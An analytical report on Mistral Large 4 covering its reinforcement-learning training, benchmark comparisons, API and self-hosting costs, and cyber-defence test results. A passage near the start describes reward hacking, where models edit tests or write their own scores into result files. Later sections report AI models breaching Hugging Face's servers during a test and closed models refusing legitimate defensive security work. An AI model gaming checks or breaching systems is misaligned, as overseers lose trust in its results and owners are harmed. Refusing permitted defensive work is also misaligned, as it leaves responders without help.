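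Tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard. If all four attempts fail, or all succeed, every relative score is zero and the model learns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that a group contains both successes and failures is 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. That is 88% for a task the model solves half the time, but only 19% for one it solves one time in twenty. Making 16 attempts at the harder task raises the probability to 56%, but takes four times as much compute.

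The check also has to be hard to cheat, because the algorithm reinforces whatever passes. A model that can edit the tests may learn to do that instead of repairing the code, a problem known as reward hacking. Reward hacking can also distort benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis gives zero to any attempt where the agent edits the test files or writes its own score into the results file.

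### What Mistral has disclosed about its method

Mistral has described its reinforcement learning in detail before. *Magistral* (2025), the paper on its first reasoning model, describes a system that Mistral built itself and that trained models without worked solutions from earlier ones. Applying reinforcement learning alone to Mistral Medium 3 raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, by nearly 50 percentage points.

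The researchers also filtered problems in two stages to select those of the right difficulty. According to *Magistral Summary*, a set of notes on the paper, they considered the second stage crucial. A single pass with the weaker Mistral Large 2 would have discarded hard problems as unsolvable, even though a better model could have learned from them.

Mistral has disclosed much less about Large 4. At the preview, it said it used the same reinforcement learning environment it offers customers through Forge, and promised to share details of its "post-training methodology" as it worked towards releasing the weights. It has since given the length of the extra training and some results, but has not said how many tasks the model practised on, who wrote them, how it scored the attempts or how much computation it used. Three weeks on all 3,800 GPUs would come to about 35% of the chip time of the two-month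 main run. The true share was probably smaller, because the same infrastructure was also serving the preview to customers.

Stanciuc reports that customer feedback guided the extra training. This could mean that customers told Mistral which jobs went wrong, so that it could write similar practice tasks, or that Mistral used their ratings or their agents' sessions directly. Stanciuc's only concrete example concerns the product more than the training. Early testers wanted to control how long the model thinks, and Mistral added the low and medium reasoning modes.

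### The two versions side by side

| Measure | Preview | Released model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Coding Agent Index | 28.3% | 41% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Intelligence Index | 27% | 25% |
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | 25 | 26 |
| Refusals of harmful cyber requests | 95% | 97% |
| Coding Agent Index | 49.8% (old tests) | 48% (new tests) |

Mistral advertises the gain in the first row, which corresponds to 56 successes in 198 attempts for the preview and 81 or 82 for the released model. If the attempts are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 4.7 points, and chance alone would produce a gap this wide in less than 1% of comparisons. The evidence is weaker if repeated attempts at a task usually end the same way. Mistral also chose which result to advertise, and a company that picks its largest gain will tend to pick one inflated by chance.

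The higher score is more impressive because the released model used fewer tokens, and models usually score higher when they work for longer. Its output per solved task fell by about half (0.70 × 28.3 / 41 = 0.48).

The one-point rise on the Intelligence Index is within the margin of error. Terminal-Bench counts for 10% of that index, so a 13-point gain there would have added 1.3 points on its own.

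Refusals rose from 95% to 96.6%, which Mistral rounds to 97% in its chart. It would take about 1,250 prompts per version to show that a difference this small was more than chance, and Mistral does not say with the result how many it used. Still, the figures suggest that the extra training did not make the model more willing to help attackers, at least when they ask directly.

Mistral also claims "massive improvements" in defensive cybersecurity, but its published scores provide little support for that. At the preview, it reported 82% on a test in which the model reproduces and repairs real security flaws. This appears to be CyberGym-E2E, on which Stanciuc reports 79% for the released model. The three-point drop may be due to chance or a change in the test.

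### Why the coding index seems to fall

Large 4 scored 48% on the Coding Agent Index, down from 49.8% for the preview. The drop isn't evidence that the model got worse at coding, because FrontierCode replaced DeepSWE in the index between the two scores. The preview's score is from version 1.5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis describes in *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*, a German edition of its methodology from September.

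Version 2.0 also changed how SWE-Atlas-QnA is graded, leaving Terminal-Bench as the only unchanged benchmark. GPT-6 Luna replaced Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, and Artificial Analysis reworded 127 of the criteria.

If the extra training had improved Large 4's Terminal-Bench score and left the other two unchanged, the preview would have scored about 44% on the new version (48 − 12.7 / 3), so the like-for-like gain would be about four points.

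### Did the model improve, or did the test conditions?

The model improved a lot on terminal tasks and hardly at all in general ability, as one would expect if Mistral trained it mainly on coding. Three quarters of the Intelligence Index measures things other than coding, such as factual knowledge, and a model learns few new facts by repairing programs. Training on coding also doesn't have to damage a model's other skills. *Magistral* reports that reinforcement learning on text preserved most of the starting model's abilities and maintained or improved its understanding of images.

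Narrow training doesn't explain why the gain shows up in only one of the two Terminal-Bench comparisons. The preview's 27% comes from the earlier version of the Intelligence Index, according to Le Fil IA. That result must also be for Terminal-Bench 4.0, because the preview already had a score on AutomationBench, which Artificial Analysis added to the index at the same time. The released model later scored 25% on the same 66 tasks. The two-point drop is well within the margin of error, but a real 13-point gain should have been visible.

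The harness may explain the difference. Mistral may have trained Large 4 in a fuller harness, where it learned habits that are of little use in the bare one Artificial Analysis uses for the Intelligence Index. If so, the improvement is real, but only customers with a suitable harness would benefit from it.

The preview's 28.3% and the released model's 41% may also have been measured under different conditions. Mistral's preview announcement attributes the first figure to Artificial Analysis, but the chart in its release post labels it "selfreported". The harness or the reasoning setting may have changed between the two tests. The released model scored 41% and 25% under different conditions, a larger gap than the 13 points between the preview and the release. A change in conditions could also have hidden a real gain on the Intelligence Index, if Artificial Analysis switched to a more restrictive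 harness when it introduced version 5 of the index.

Practice on very similar tasks is another possible cause. A Terminal-Bench task has the same parts as a reinforcement learning environment, so Mistral could easily have built thousands of tasks like it. That would be legitimate, but the score would then overstate the model's skill at less familiar work. Training on the benchmark's own tasks, which are public along with their solutions, would make the score meaningless. The 25% is some evidence against this, since a memorised solution should help in any harness. Large 4's good result on FrontierCode 2.0, whose tasks are private, shows that the model can handle unfamiliar code, but without a score for the preview, we can't tell from that result whether the extra training helped.

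Of these explanations, a difference in the harness fits the numbers best, whether it affected what the model learned or only how it was measured. Running both versions in the same two harnesses, with the same reasoning setting, would settle which explanation is right. The published weights come from the improved model, so outsiders can run this test only if Mistral gives them access to the preview.

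### "No signs of saturation"

In its release post, Mistral writes that "gains continue to accelerate, with no signs of saturation." These are two separate claims. Acceleration means that each week of training brings more improvement than the last, while saturation would mean that further training brings little or none.

The charts in the post compare the preview with the released model, which gives two points on the curve. Many different curves pass through both. These invented examples all start at 28% and end at 41%:

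| Course of training | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slowing | 28% | 35% | 39% | 41% |
| Steady | 28% | 32% | 37% | 41% |
| Accelerating | 28% | 30% | 34% | 41% |

A fourth week might add one point in the first case and ten in the last. Even weekly scores would not reliably distinguish the cases, because each score, based on 198 attempts, has a standard error of more than three points.

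To support its claim, Mistral would have to publish scores from many stages of the training, measured in the same harness on a large set of tasks the model had not trained on, and plot them against the amount of computation. Developers often use a scale on which each step doubles the computation. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain takes twice as much computation as the one before. A developer could therefore truthfully report no saturation even as further progress was becoming too expensive.

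Percentages can also make steady improvement look like acceleration. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), rose from 0.39 to 0.69 between the two versions, a factor of 1.76. If they had grown by the same factor in the preceding period, the score would have risen from 18% to 28%. Another such step would take it from 41% to 55%. The three gains would be 10, 13 and 14 percentage points, although the odds would have grown by the same factor each time.

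Maier calls the statement about saturation "a forecast, not a result". That is a little harsh, since Mistral presumably has scores from the weeks in between and may be describing them accurately, but outsiders can't check. At the preview, Guillaume Lample told Franzen that he expected the model to improve as reinforcement learning concluded, and it did, at least on the test Mistral highlights.

Mistral does not appear to have released a further-trained version of Large 4 by early December 2026, so there are no later results to check the claim against. When one arrives, its Terminal-Bench score will probably be for version 4.1 of the benchmark. The right comparison will be with the October model's score on the corrected 4.1 tests, not with the 41% from October.

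## What does it cost to use?

Through Mistral's API, Large 4 costs $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. A short summary costs about a cent, and a long coding job costs roughly a dollar. Large 4 needs far fewer tokens than GLM-5.3 for coding, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro score higher on the Intelligence Index and cost less per task. Renting a server is usually cheaper than using the API only if the server is busy for most of the day.

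### How a request becomes a bill

The cost of a task depends on the price per token, the number of tokens the model reads and the number it writes. Mistral AI charges for most of its models by the million tokens and counts input and output separately. Aalborg University's *Models and Pricing*, a guide for its own users, explains that input includes the user's latest question, the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the whole conversation so far. Output is everything the model generates, normally including its reasoning.

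cost = (tokens read × $0.70 + tokens written × $2.10) / 1,000,000

Output costs more because the model produces it one token at a time, while it can process the tokens of a prompt together.

Aalborg University estimates the token use and cost of some common tasks on two earlier Mistral models. The last column shows the cost of the same tasks at Large 4's prices.

| Task | Tokens read | Tokens written | Small 4 | Large 3 | Large 4 |
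| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise a five-page paper | 3,000 | 500 | $0.0008 | $0.002 | $0.003 |
| Extract data from 100 short texts | 50,000 | 10,000 | $0.014 | $0.040 | $0.056 |

These estimates don't include reasoning tokens. If Large 4 writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it summarises the paper, the cost rises from 0.3 cents to 1.4 cents.

Mistral also charges less for cached input, which is text the API has already processed at the start of an earlier request. At the preview, the price was $0.07 per million cached tokens, about a tenth of the normal input price. The examples below assume this price still applies.

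### Why a coding task takes millions of tokens

Large 4 used an average of 8.5 million tokens per task on the Coding Agent Index, about eight times its context window. The total can exceed the window because a coding agent resends the whole conversation at every step, and those tokens count as new input each time.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and works for 100 steps. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and the tools return another 1,000, so the conversation grows by 1,500. Over n steps, the model reads:

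10,000 × n + 1,500 × n × (n − 1) / 2

For 100 steps, that is 8.4 million tokens. With the 50,000 tokens it writes, the total is very close to Large 4's average.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New input | 158,500 | $0.70 | $0.11 |
| Cached input | 8,266,500 | $0.07 | $0.58 |
| Output | 50,000 | $2.10 | $0.11 |
| Total | 8,475,000 | | $0.80 |

Without caching, the same task would cost $6.00. An agent can lose most of this discount by changing something early in the conversation, such as a timestamp in the instructions, because the cache only works up to the first difference.

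According to Mistral, Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3, which must have used about 16 million. The difference in steps may be smaller, because the tokens an agent reads grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. In this example, an agent reaches 16 million tokens after 140 steps. At the same prices, that task would cost $1.40, so the 100-step version is 43% cheaper.

Nolan reports the 47% as evidence that Large 4 is more efficient than its Chinese open-weight rivals in general. The figure covers only GLM-5.3.

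### Low, medium and high reasoning

The released model has three reasoning modes. High is the default, so a developer who doesn't change the setting pays for the most expensive mode. Low replaces an earlier setting called "None".

| Mode | What Mistral recommends it for | Intelligence Index | Cost per index task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | simple tasks | not listed | not listed |
| Medium | everyday tasks | 23 | about $1.40 |
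| High | the hardest tasks, where precision matters | 26 | $2.06 |

The 48% on the Coding Agent Index and the 8.5 million tokens per task are presumably for high mode. Mistral plots both high and medium modes on its chart of coding scores and token use, but doesn't print the values for medium.

One way to save money is to try every task in medium mode first and repeat only the failures in high mode. If medium costs two thirds as much as high and solves a share p of the tasks, the average cost is:

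2/3 × high + (1 − p) × high

This is less than the cost of using high mode for everything only if p is more than two thirds. A team whose agent mostly makes small, routine changes could save money this way if an automatic test shows which attempts failed. For work as hard as the Intelligence Index, where most attempts fail in either mode, starting with high would be cheaper.

### Did the price really halve?

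The list price fell from $1.36 to $0.70 per million input tokens and from $4.18 to $2.10 per million output tokens. Few customers probably noticed, because Mistral discounted the preview from the start. On 6 October, its price page showed the original list prices next to half-price figures of $0.68 and $2.09. MapleHill Labs' *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price tracker, recorded the lower figures the next morning. At the current prices, which Maier gave on 9 November, input costs 3% more than during the preview and output costs almost the same.

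Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $5.54 per Intelligence Index task for the preview and $2.06 for the released model, a fall of 63%, but the discount may account for part of that fall. Its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* defines the measure as a weighted average cost in dollars, so it depends on both prices and token use.

If the $5.54 is based on list prices, halving them would have reduced it to about $2.80. In that case, the model must also have used about 26% fewer tokens to reach $2.06. The lower price would then account for most of the $3.48 saved, at $2.74 if the price cut is counted first or $2.02 if the drop in token use is counted first.

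If Artificial Analysis instead used the discounted prices that customers were paying, the price explains none of the fall, and token use must have dropped by more than 60%. Mistral reports that the released model wrote only 30% fewer tokens than the preview on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop and fits list prices much better.

In that case, a customer with the discount would have paid about $2.77 for the same work on the preview, not $5.54. The cost has since fallen by roughly a quarter from that discounted price, entirely because the model uses fewer tokens.

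The comparison is also valid only if both costs come from the same version of the index. If the $5.54 figure predates version 5, it covers different tasks, and even the estimate of a quarter is unreliable.

### Is it cheaper than its rivals?

When the preview came out, LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called its running cost the model's biggest flaw. Nolan reports that in Artificial Analysis' tests at the time, comparably capable open models cost less than a quarter as much per task. If the released model's cost has fallen by the full 63% and its rivals' costs haven't changed, it would still cost about one and a half times as much as they do (4 × 0.37), and more if the fall was smaller.

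Large 4 is poor value as a general model, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro both score higher on the Intelligence Index and cost less per task.

For coding, whether Large 4 is cheaper than GLM-5.3 depends on what a customer pays for GLM-5.3. Large 4 uses 53% as many tokens, so GLM-5.3 is cheaper per task only if its average price per token is less than 53% of Large 4's. That average has to include the price of cached input, which makes up more than 97% of all tokens in the example above. A provider with cheap output but no discount for cached input could easily be the more expensive one.

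Large 4 is far more capable than Mistral's earlier Medium 3.5 and costs less than half as much per token. MapleHill Labs lists Medium 3.5 at $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output. Small 4 is still much cheaper for simple jobs, at $0.15 and $0.60.

A model with a lower price per attempt can also cost more per success if it fails more often. Suppose Large 4 costs $0.80 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a rival costs $0.40 and succeeds 40% of the time. In API fees alone, the rival is cheaper, at $1.00 per success against $1.60. But if a programmer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt, every attempt costs another $10. Large 4 then costs $21.60 per success and the rival $26.00. When people check the results, a few percentage points of reliability can save more money than a lower token price.

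### When does a rented machine pay off?

The smallest server that can run Mistral's compressed version has four B200 GPUs. We assume that each GPU rents for $5 per hour, or $20 per hour for the server. We also assume that the server handles 100 users with short conversations, generates 20 tokens per second for each user (well below the theoretical limit of 55), and processes three input tokens for every output token.

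At full load, the machine then writes 7.2 million tokens an hour and reads 21.6 million. Mistral would charge for the same work:

7.2 × $2.10 + 21.6 × $0.70 = $30.24

The break-even utilisation, the share of the rented time for which the machine must be fully busy, is 20 / 30.24 = 66%, or about 16 hours a day. The result changes a lot with the rent and the speed:

| Rent per hour | Output tokens per second | Same work through the API | Break-even utilisation |
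| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | 2,000 | $30.24 | 66% |
| $12 | 2,000 | $30.24 | 40% |
| $20 | 3,000 | $45.36 | 44% |
| $20 | 1,000 | $15.12 | none: the API is always cheaper |

Most offices would use the model far too little for renting a machine to be cheaper than paying Mistral. A company with 1,000 employees, each of whom has the model read 30,000 tokens and write 10,000 a day, would pay Mistral $42 a day. Renting the machine would cost $480 a day, and it would be idle about 94% of the time. Even if the company switched it off at night, ten hours' rent would be $200.

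The API's low price is part of the reason. At the original list prices, the same hour of work would have cost $59.47 on the API, and the machine would have broken even at 34% utilisation. Mistral made the discount permanent, which weakened the financial case for self-hosting the model.

Coding agents change the calculation because their conversations are long. At $0.80 per task, the machine has to complete 25 tasks an hour to cover its rent. Four B200s can hold only about five long sessions at once, so each task would have to finish within 12 minutes. If a task takes 100 steps, that leaves seven seconds per step, including the time the agent's commands take to run, which is probably too short for a project with a slow test suite. Four B300s can hold about 30 such sessions. Even at twice the rent, each task could take 36 minutes, as long as there is enough work to keep all 30 sessions going.

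The example leaves out several costs of running a server. Someone has to install the software, apply security updates and respond when the machine fails. If this work takes half an engineer's time, at $5,000 a month, it adds almost $7 an hour and raises the break-even from 66% to 89%. A service that must not go down needs a second machine, which doubles the rent. Storage, data transfer and the weeks of testing before anyone can use the system cost extra. An organisation that buys its hardware pays no rent, but it does pay for the hardware, electricity and cooling, and the hardware loses value as faster chips appear.

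The API figure also excludes taxes, any surcharge for priority service or a particular region, and any discount for batch jobs that can wait. Mistral can change its API prices, whereas a long rental contract fixes the cost of the machine. That may be an advantage, or an expensive mistake if prices keep falling.

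## How useful is it for cyber defence?

Large 4 is good at finding and repairing security flaws when it can read a program's source code, though two Chinese open-weight models score higher overall. It did badly in an outside test without source code. Its main advantage over the leading closed models is that it does work they often refuse. This matters more than skill to some security teams, but it also means Large 4 ranks higher than it would if every model attempted every task.

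### Find, confirm, repair

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner doesn't want. Security teams try to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. They search the code for possible flaws, confirm which ones are real, and fix those without breaking anything else.

A model that can confirm flaws can save programmers a lot of time. Suppose a scan of a large program produces 200 warnings, of which 20 are real flaws. If a programmer needs an hour to check each warning, the team spends 180 hours on false alarms. A model that can demonstrate 16 of the 20 flaws lets the team start repairing those 16 the same day.

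A vulnerability is usually demonstrated with a proof of concept, which Vals AI defines as a concrete input file that reliably reproduces the vulnerability. If the file no longer makes the program fail after a repair, and the program's ordinary tests still pass, the repair probably works.

An attacker would want the same file, so this step resembles an attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes the ability to find a weakness from the ability to design an exploit for it. An attacker needs both, while a defender can usually stop at a harmless crash on a test machine. But a request to crash a program looks much the same from either, and a model can't check whether the user has permission to test the program.

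### What the Cyber Index measures

Artificial Analysis launched its Cyber Index in September 2026. Collinear AI and Vercel contributed private tests, and IBM and Nvidia advised on the design. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the models always work from the source code and never have to produce a working exploit.

| Test | What the model does | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CWE-Bench-AA | finds a flaw in a described part of a real project and repairs it | 120, private |
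| DeepsecBench-AA | finds flaws in application code, which experts have already checked | private |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | finds, reproduces and repairs memory-safety flaws | 131, one per project |

Memory-safety flaws let a program read or write memory outside the area meant for it. They are common in C and C++, which many operating systems and browsers are written in. The 131 tasks come from *CyberGym-E2E*, a collection of 920 real vulnerabilities in 139 open-source projects.

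Mistral published the index scores for Large 4 and its open-weight rivals, and Stanciuc gives most of the CyberGym-E2E scores. Artificial Analysis may weight the three tests differently, but if they count equally, these figures also give each model's average on the other two:

average on the other two = (3 × index − CyberGym-E2E) / 2

| Model | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E | Average on the other two |
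| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 76% | 47.5% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% | 79% | 44.5% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% | 79% | 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% | 74% | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | not listed | |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% | 29% | 39.5% |
| Beam 1.0 | 34% | not listed | |

Large 4 is third on the index, practically level with the much smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, so the index doesn't support Stock's description of it as the best open-weight model for cyber work. Mistral's narrower claim at the preview, that the model was well ahead of open-weight models from outside China, is consistent with its 17-point lead over Beam 1.0. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concludes that Artificial Analysis' tests bear out Mistral's claims about cybersecurity, though the tests show a capable model rather than the best one.

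The last column, which rounding could shift by about a point, suggests that Large 4's ranking is due to its CyberGym-E2E score. On the other two tests, it appears to be slightly behind both GLM models and well behind DeepSeek and MiMo. CWE-Bench covers all ten categories in the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of the most serious risks in web applications, so a company that mainly builds websites should check the score on each test before choosing Large 4 for its index result.

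### How good is 79% on CyberGym-E2E?

A score of 79%, or about 104 of the 131 flaws, is a strong result for a task with three steps. If an agent has to complete all three and succeeds at each 92% of the time, it finishes only 78% of the tasks (0.92³ = 0.78).

The preview scored 82%, or about 107 flaws, which Mistral called the highest score of any model. By the release, MiMo had the same score as Large 4. With one attempt per task, the difference between two scores in this range has a standard error of about five percentage points, so Large 4, MiMo, DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 Flash are tied on this test.

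CyberGym-E2E also leaves out much of what security teams do. It focuses on C and C++, and Vals AI's CyberBench, which also uses reproducible flaws from open-source projects, has a similar focus. Vals AI says most CyberBench tasks involve faults in native code. Web application security, identity systems, malware analysis and network intrusion are largely missing from it.

### Skill and willingness

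Mistral's claim to the highest score needs another qualification. According to Mistral, some of the best closed models get almost no points on CyberGym-E2E because they refuse the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are among them. A score on such a test combines two things:

score = share of tasks the model attempts × success rate on those tasks

Tasks that a model doesn't attempt count as failures, so the score is almost useless as a measure of skill for a model that attempts few of them. A model that would succeed 95% of the time but attempts only 3% of the tasks scores about 3%, while a less skilled model that attempts every task and succeeds 79% of the time scores 79%.

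GPT-6 Astra's near-zero result is clearly of this kind, because the model doesn't lack the ability to reproduce a crash. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both beat the hardest cyber range so far from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a simulated network in which an agent has to plan and carry out a long series of steps.

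The preview's 82% was therefore the highest score among models that would do the work under ordinary access. The same qualification applies to Mistral's statement that the preview was among the world's top five models on the Cyber Index.

For an ordinary customer, a refusal is still a failure, because the work doesn't get done. Large security companies may be able to use less restricted models. Baptista and Chen report that Anthropic offers Mythos, a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations. eWeek's *OpenAI Astra vs. CrowdStrike SafeMind* says OpenAI planned a similar restriction for Astra's advanced cyber work, and notes that the results it discusses came from a version with special access. For organisations with such access, those versions are the relevant comparison for Large 4. A small software company without it has to choose among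 the models that will accept its requests.

Testers handle refusals differently. Artificial Analysis shows "safety blocks" separately from successes in its Cyber Index chart. BB Arena, a benchmark of attacks on practice websites, excludes a model from its ranking if refusals stopped it in more than 10 of 100 tasks. Its November 2026 ranking omits 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting for that reason. The resulting ranking is closer to a ranking by skill, but it may leave out some of the most skilled models.

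The evidence mostly supports Mistral's claim that Large 4 does legitimate defensive work "without unnecessary refusals". The model solved 79% of the CyberGym-E2E tasks, so it refused at most 21% of them, and some of its failures must have been ordinary mistakes. BB Arena recorded no refusals from it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that now allows a broader check, since it measures both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones.

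### Does refusal explain GLM-5.3's 29%?

GLM-5.3 scored 50 points below Large 4 on CyberGym-E2E, although almost all other evidence suggests it is one of the most skilled open-weight models in this field. It scored 84.5% on the related CyberGym test, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 (editorial staff at ChinaTechNews, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026)). SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai used it to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some about 40 years old.

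Those figures come from Z.ai, but others reached a similar view. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, a competitor, also found the model highly capable.

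The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash scored 74% on the same test. If GLM-5.3 is just as skilled, it must have attempted only about 39% of the tasks (29 / 74) and refused the rest. That is plausible, because Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai intended to strengthen the model's safeguards before publishing it and to limit its most sensitive cyber functions to verified users.

Other evidence suggests otherwise. Fasano and colleagues describe the safeguards as weak and found simple ways around them. Refusals are still possible in a benchmark, where nobody tries to bypass the safeguards, but BB Arena recorded none from GLM-5.3 in 100 tasks that look much more like attacks. Perhaps Artificial Analysis used a hosted service with an extra filter, and BB Arena used one without. GLM-5.3 may also have had a technical problem, such as tool calls that the harness couldn't read.

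Refusal is the most likely explanation for GLM-5.3's low score on CyberGym-E2E, and lack of skill is the least likely, but the published scores don't settle it. If the three tests in the Cyber Index count equally, a score of 79% on CyberGym-E2E would bring GLM-5.3 to about 53% on the whole index, two points above Large 4. A team that can run either model on its own servers should try both on a few old flaws from its own code, since this would avoid any filter on a hosted service.

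### Cybench and the limits of competition exercises

The preview solved 37 of the 40 exercises (93%) in Cybench, a benchmark drawn from security competitions. Mistral calls this one of the highest scores reported for an open-weight model. Contestants in such competitions typically look for hidden text in programs that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable.

The result shows that Large 4 has broad security knowledge, but it is weak evidence of how the model compares with its rivals. Only three exercises were left to solve, and each is worth 2.5 percentage points. Participants also tend to publish their solutions after a competition, so models may have seen some of them in training. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to stay difficult for years are "saturated in months".

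Competition exercises may also test the wrong skills. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that real attacks are much simpler than most of these exercises, because criminals want easy money. A defender may gain more from a model that reliably catches common mistakes than from one that can solve elaborate puzzles.

Mistral also says that in its internal tests Large 4 was useful for analysing malware, deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first and writing detection rules, which security software uses to recognise signs of an attack. The announcement includes no scores for these tasks, although many security teams spend more time on them than on searching source code.

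### The breach at Hugging Face

The best-known example of refusals hindering a defender is from July 2026, after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's servers during a test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but the models refused much of the work because of their safety rules. The team switched to an open model from Z.ai.

A team responding to a breach has to work out what the intruder did, which systems are affected and how to close the way in. To get a model's help, the team has to show it the intruder's commands and programs and ask what they do. A safety filter can misclassify this as a request for help with an attack. Special access might solve the problem, but a team with an intruder on its servers has little time to wait for a company to approve its application.

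Mistral uses the same argument to sell Large 4. In its October announcement, it warns that refusals can block legitimate incident response, and that losing a model during an incident can itself become a security risk. The Hugging Face case is good evidence for the first point, but it doesn't show that defenders need Mistral's model in particular, since the team used a Chinese one.

The Chinese model was probably GLM-5.2, which AISI tested as one of two candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time. It can't have been GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched only in August. Large 4 would have given the team a European alternative, but no published score measures how well it would have done the job. The Cyber Index doesn't cover incident response yet, although Artificial Analysis plans to add it.

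### Testing a system from the outside

Some customers already use Large 4 for automated penetration testing, in which an organisation tries to break into its own systems to find weak points. Stanciuc writes that their agents look for ways into the customers' applications and report what they find.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests something very close to this by running each model as an agent on 100 practice websites and web services, which BB Arena calls labs. The agent gets no source code or hints. Each lab has four steps, from the first break to the end of a chain of flaws, and the agent must prove all four to solve it. If it fails, it gets a second attempt.

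| Model | Labs solved, of 100 | Steps proved, of 400 | Cost per solved lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 22 | 178 | $41.97 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 168 | $1.59 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 12 | 117 | $2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 115 | $46.88 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 8 | 102 | $4.52 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3 | 80 | $34.60 |

Large 4 came 19th out of 20 ranked entries. None of the models in the table refused a lab, so refusals don't explain its score. The five-lab gap between Large 4 and GLM-5.3 could be luck, but the 18-lab gap between Large 4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is about four times its standard error. DeepSeek also cost less than a twentieth as much per solved lab.

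The 80 steps are a little more encouraging than the three solved labs, because a defender who learns of the first weak point can close it without knowing how far an attacker could have gone from there. Large 4 completed nearly half as many steps as DeepSeek, but solved only one seventh as many labs.

BB Arena's operator also sells practice labs for training AI models, so it has a commercial reason to publish a test that models find difficult, though that wouldn't favour one model over another. Using the same harness for every model might favour some of them, since Large 4 also did much worse on terminal tasks when Artificial Analysis ran it in a very simple harness. The security company CrowdStrike says that changing the harness made a dramatic difference in its own vulnerability research with the same class of models. A specialist could therefore get more out of Large 4 than BB Arena did,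 but would have to build or buy the tools.

### What Booz Allen found

In its release post, Mistral quotes some of the security companies that tried the model. One of them, the American consultancy Booz Allen, tested Large 4 on an internal benchmark for analysing source code and says the model matched the "vulnerability detection recall rates" of other leading cyber models at an attractive cost.

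Recall is the share of known flaws that a model finds. If a program has 100 known flaws and a model finds 80, the model's recall is 80%. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a model that finds those 80 flaws and raises 20 false alarms has the same recall as one that finds them and raises 2,000. The second would be of little use to a team that has to check every warning.

The statement reports a measured result, but readers can't compare it with anything because Booz Allen doesn't name the other models or give the recall rate, the number of false alarms or the cost. Booz Allen has a public benchmark, the Cyber Weapon Index, which Sanabria describes as two tests, one of them for finding vulnerabilities. A score on the index would have let readers compare the model with others.

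Booz Allen also praises the freedom to adapt Large 4 and to run it where a client's data has to stay. These are good reasons for a consultancy to choose an open-weight model, but they are not test results. The customers who use Large 4 for penetration testing evidently consider it worth trying, but a count of the real flaws it found would be stronger evidence.

### The Orange Cyberdefense variant

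On the day Mistral released the weights, Orange Cyberdefense announced that it would get early access to a special variant of Large 4. The company is the security branch of the French telecoms group Orange, has more than 3,300 specialists, and runs security for other organisations. It describes itself as Mistral's first European "design partner" among such companies.

Orange Cyberdefense says in its press release that the variant is "optimized for advanced cybersecurity workflows", but neither company explains there how it was optimised. Mistral may have trained the model further on security tasks, relaxed its restrictions as it did for some testers of the preview, or done both. Hugues Foulon, chief executive of Orange Cyberdefense, speaks of a European cyber AI "trained by our experts", and the company says that experience from real work will help improve the model, which suggests that the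 variant will keep changing as Orange uses it.

Orange will first use the variant for penetration tests and technical audits, to explore more ways an attacker might proceed. It will also use the variant after incidents to analyse the traces an intruder left and reconstruct the attack. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026) also lists vulnerability analysis as a use.

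Orange will gradually build the variant into some of the services it provides to customers, rather than giving them the variant itself. It will run the variant on computers in Europe, and promises to control access, log what the system does and test the model's own security. Human experts remain responsible for all critical actions.

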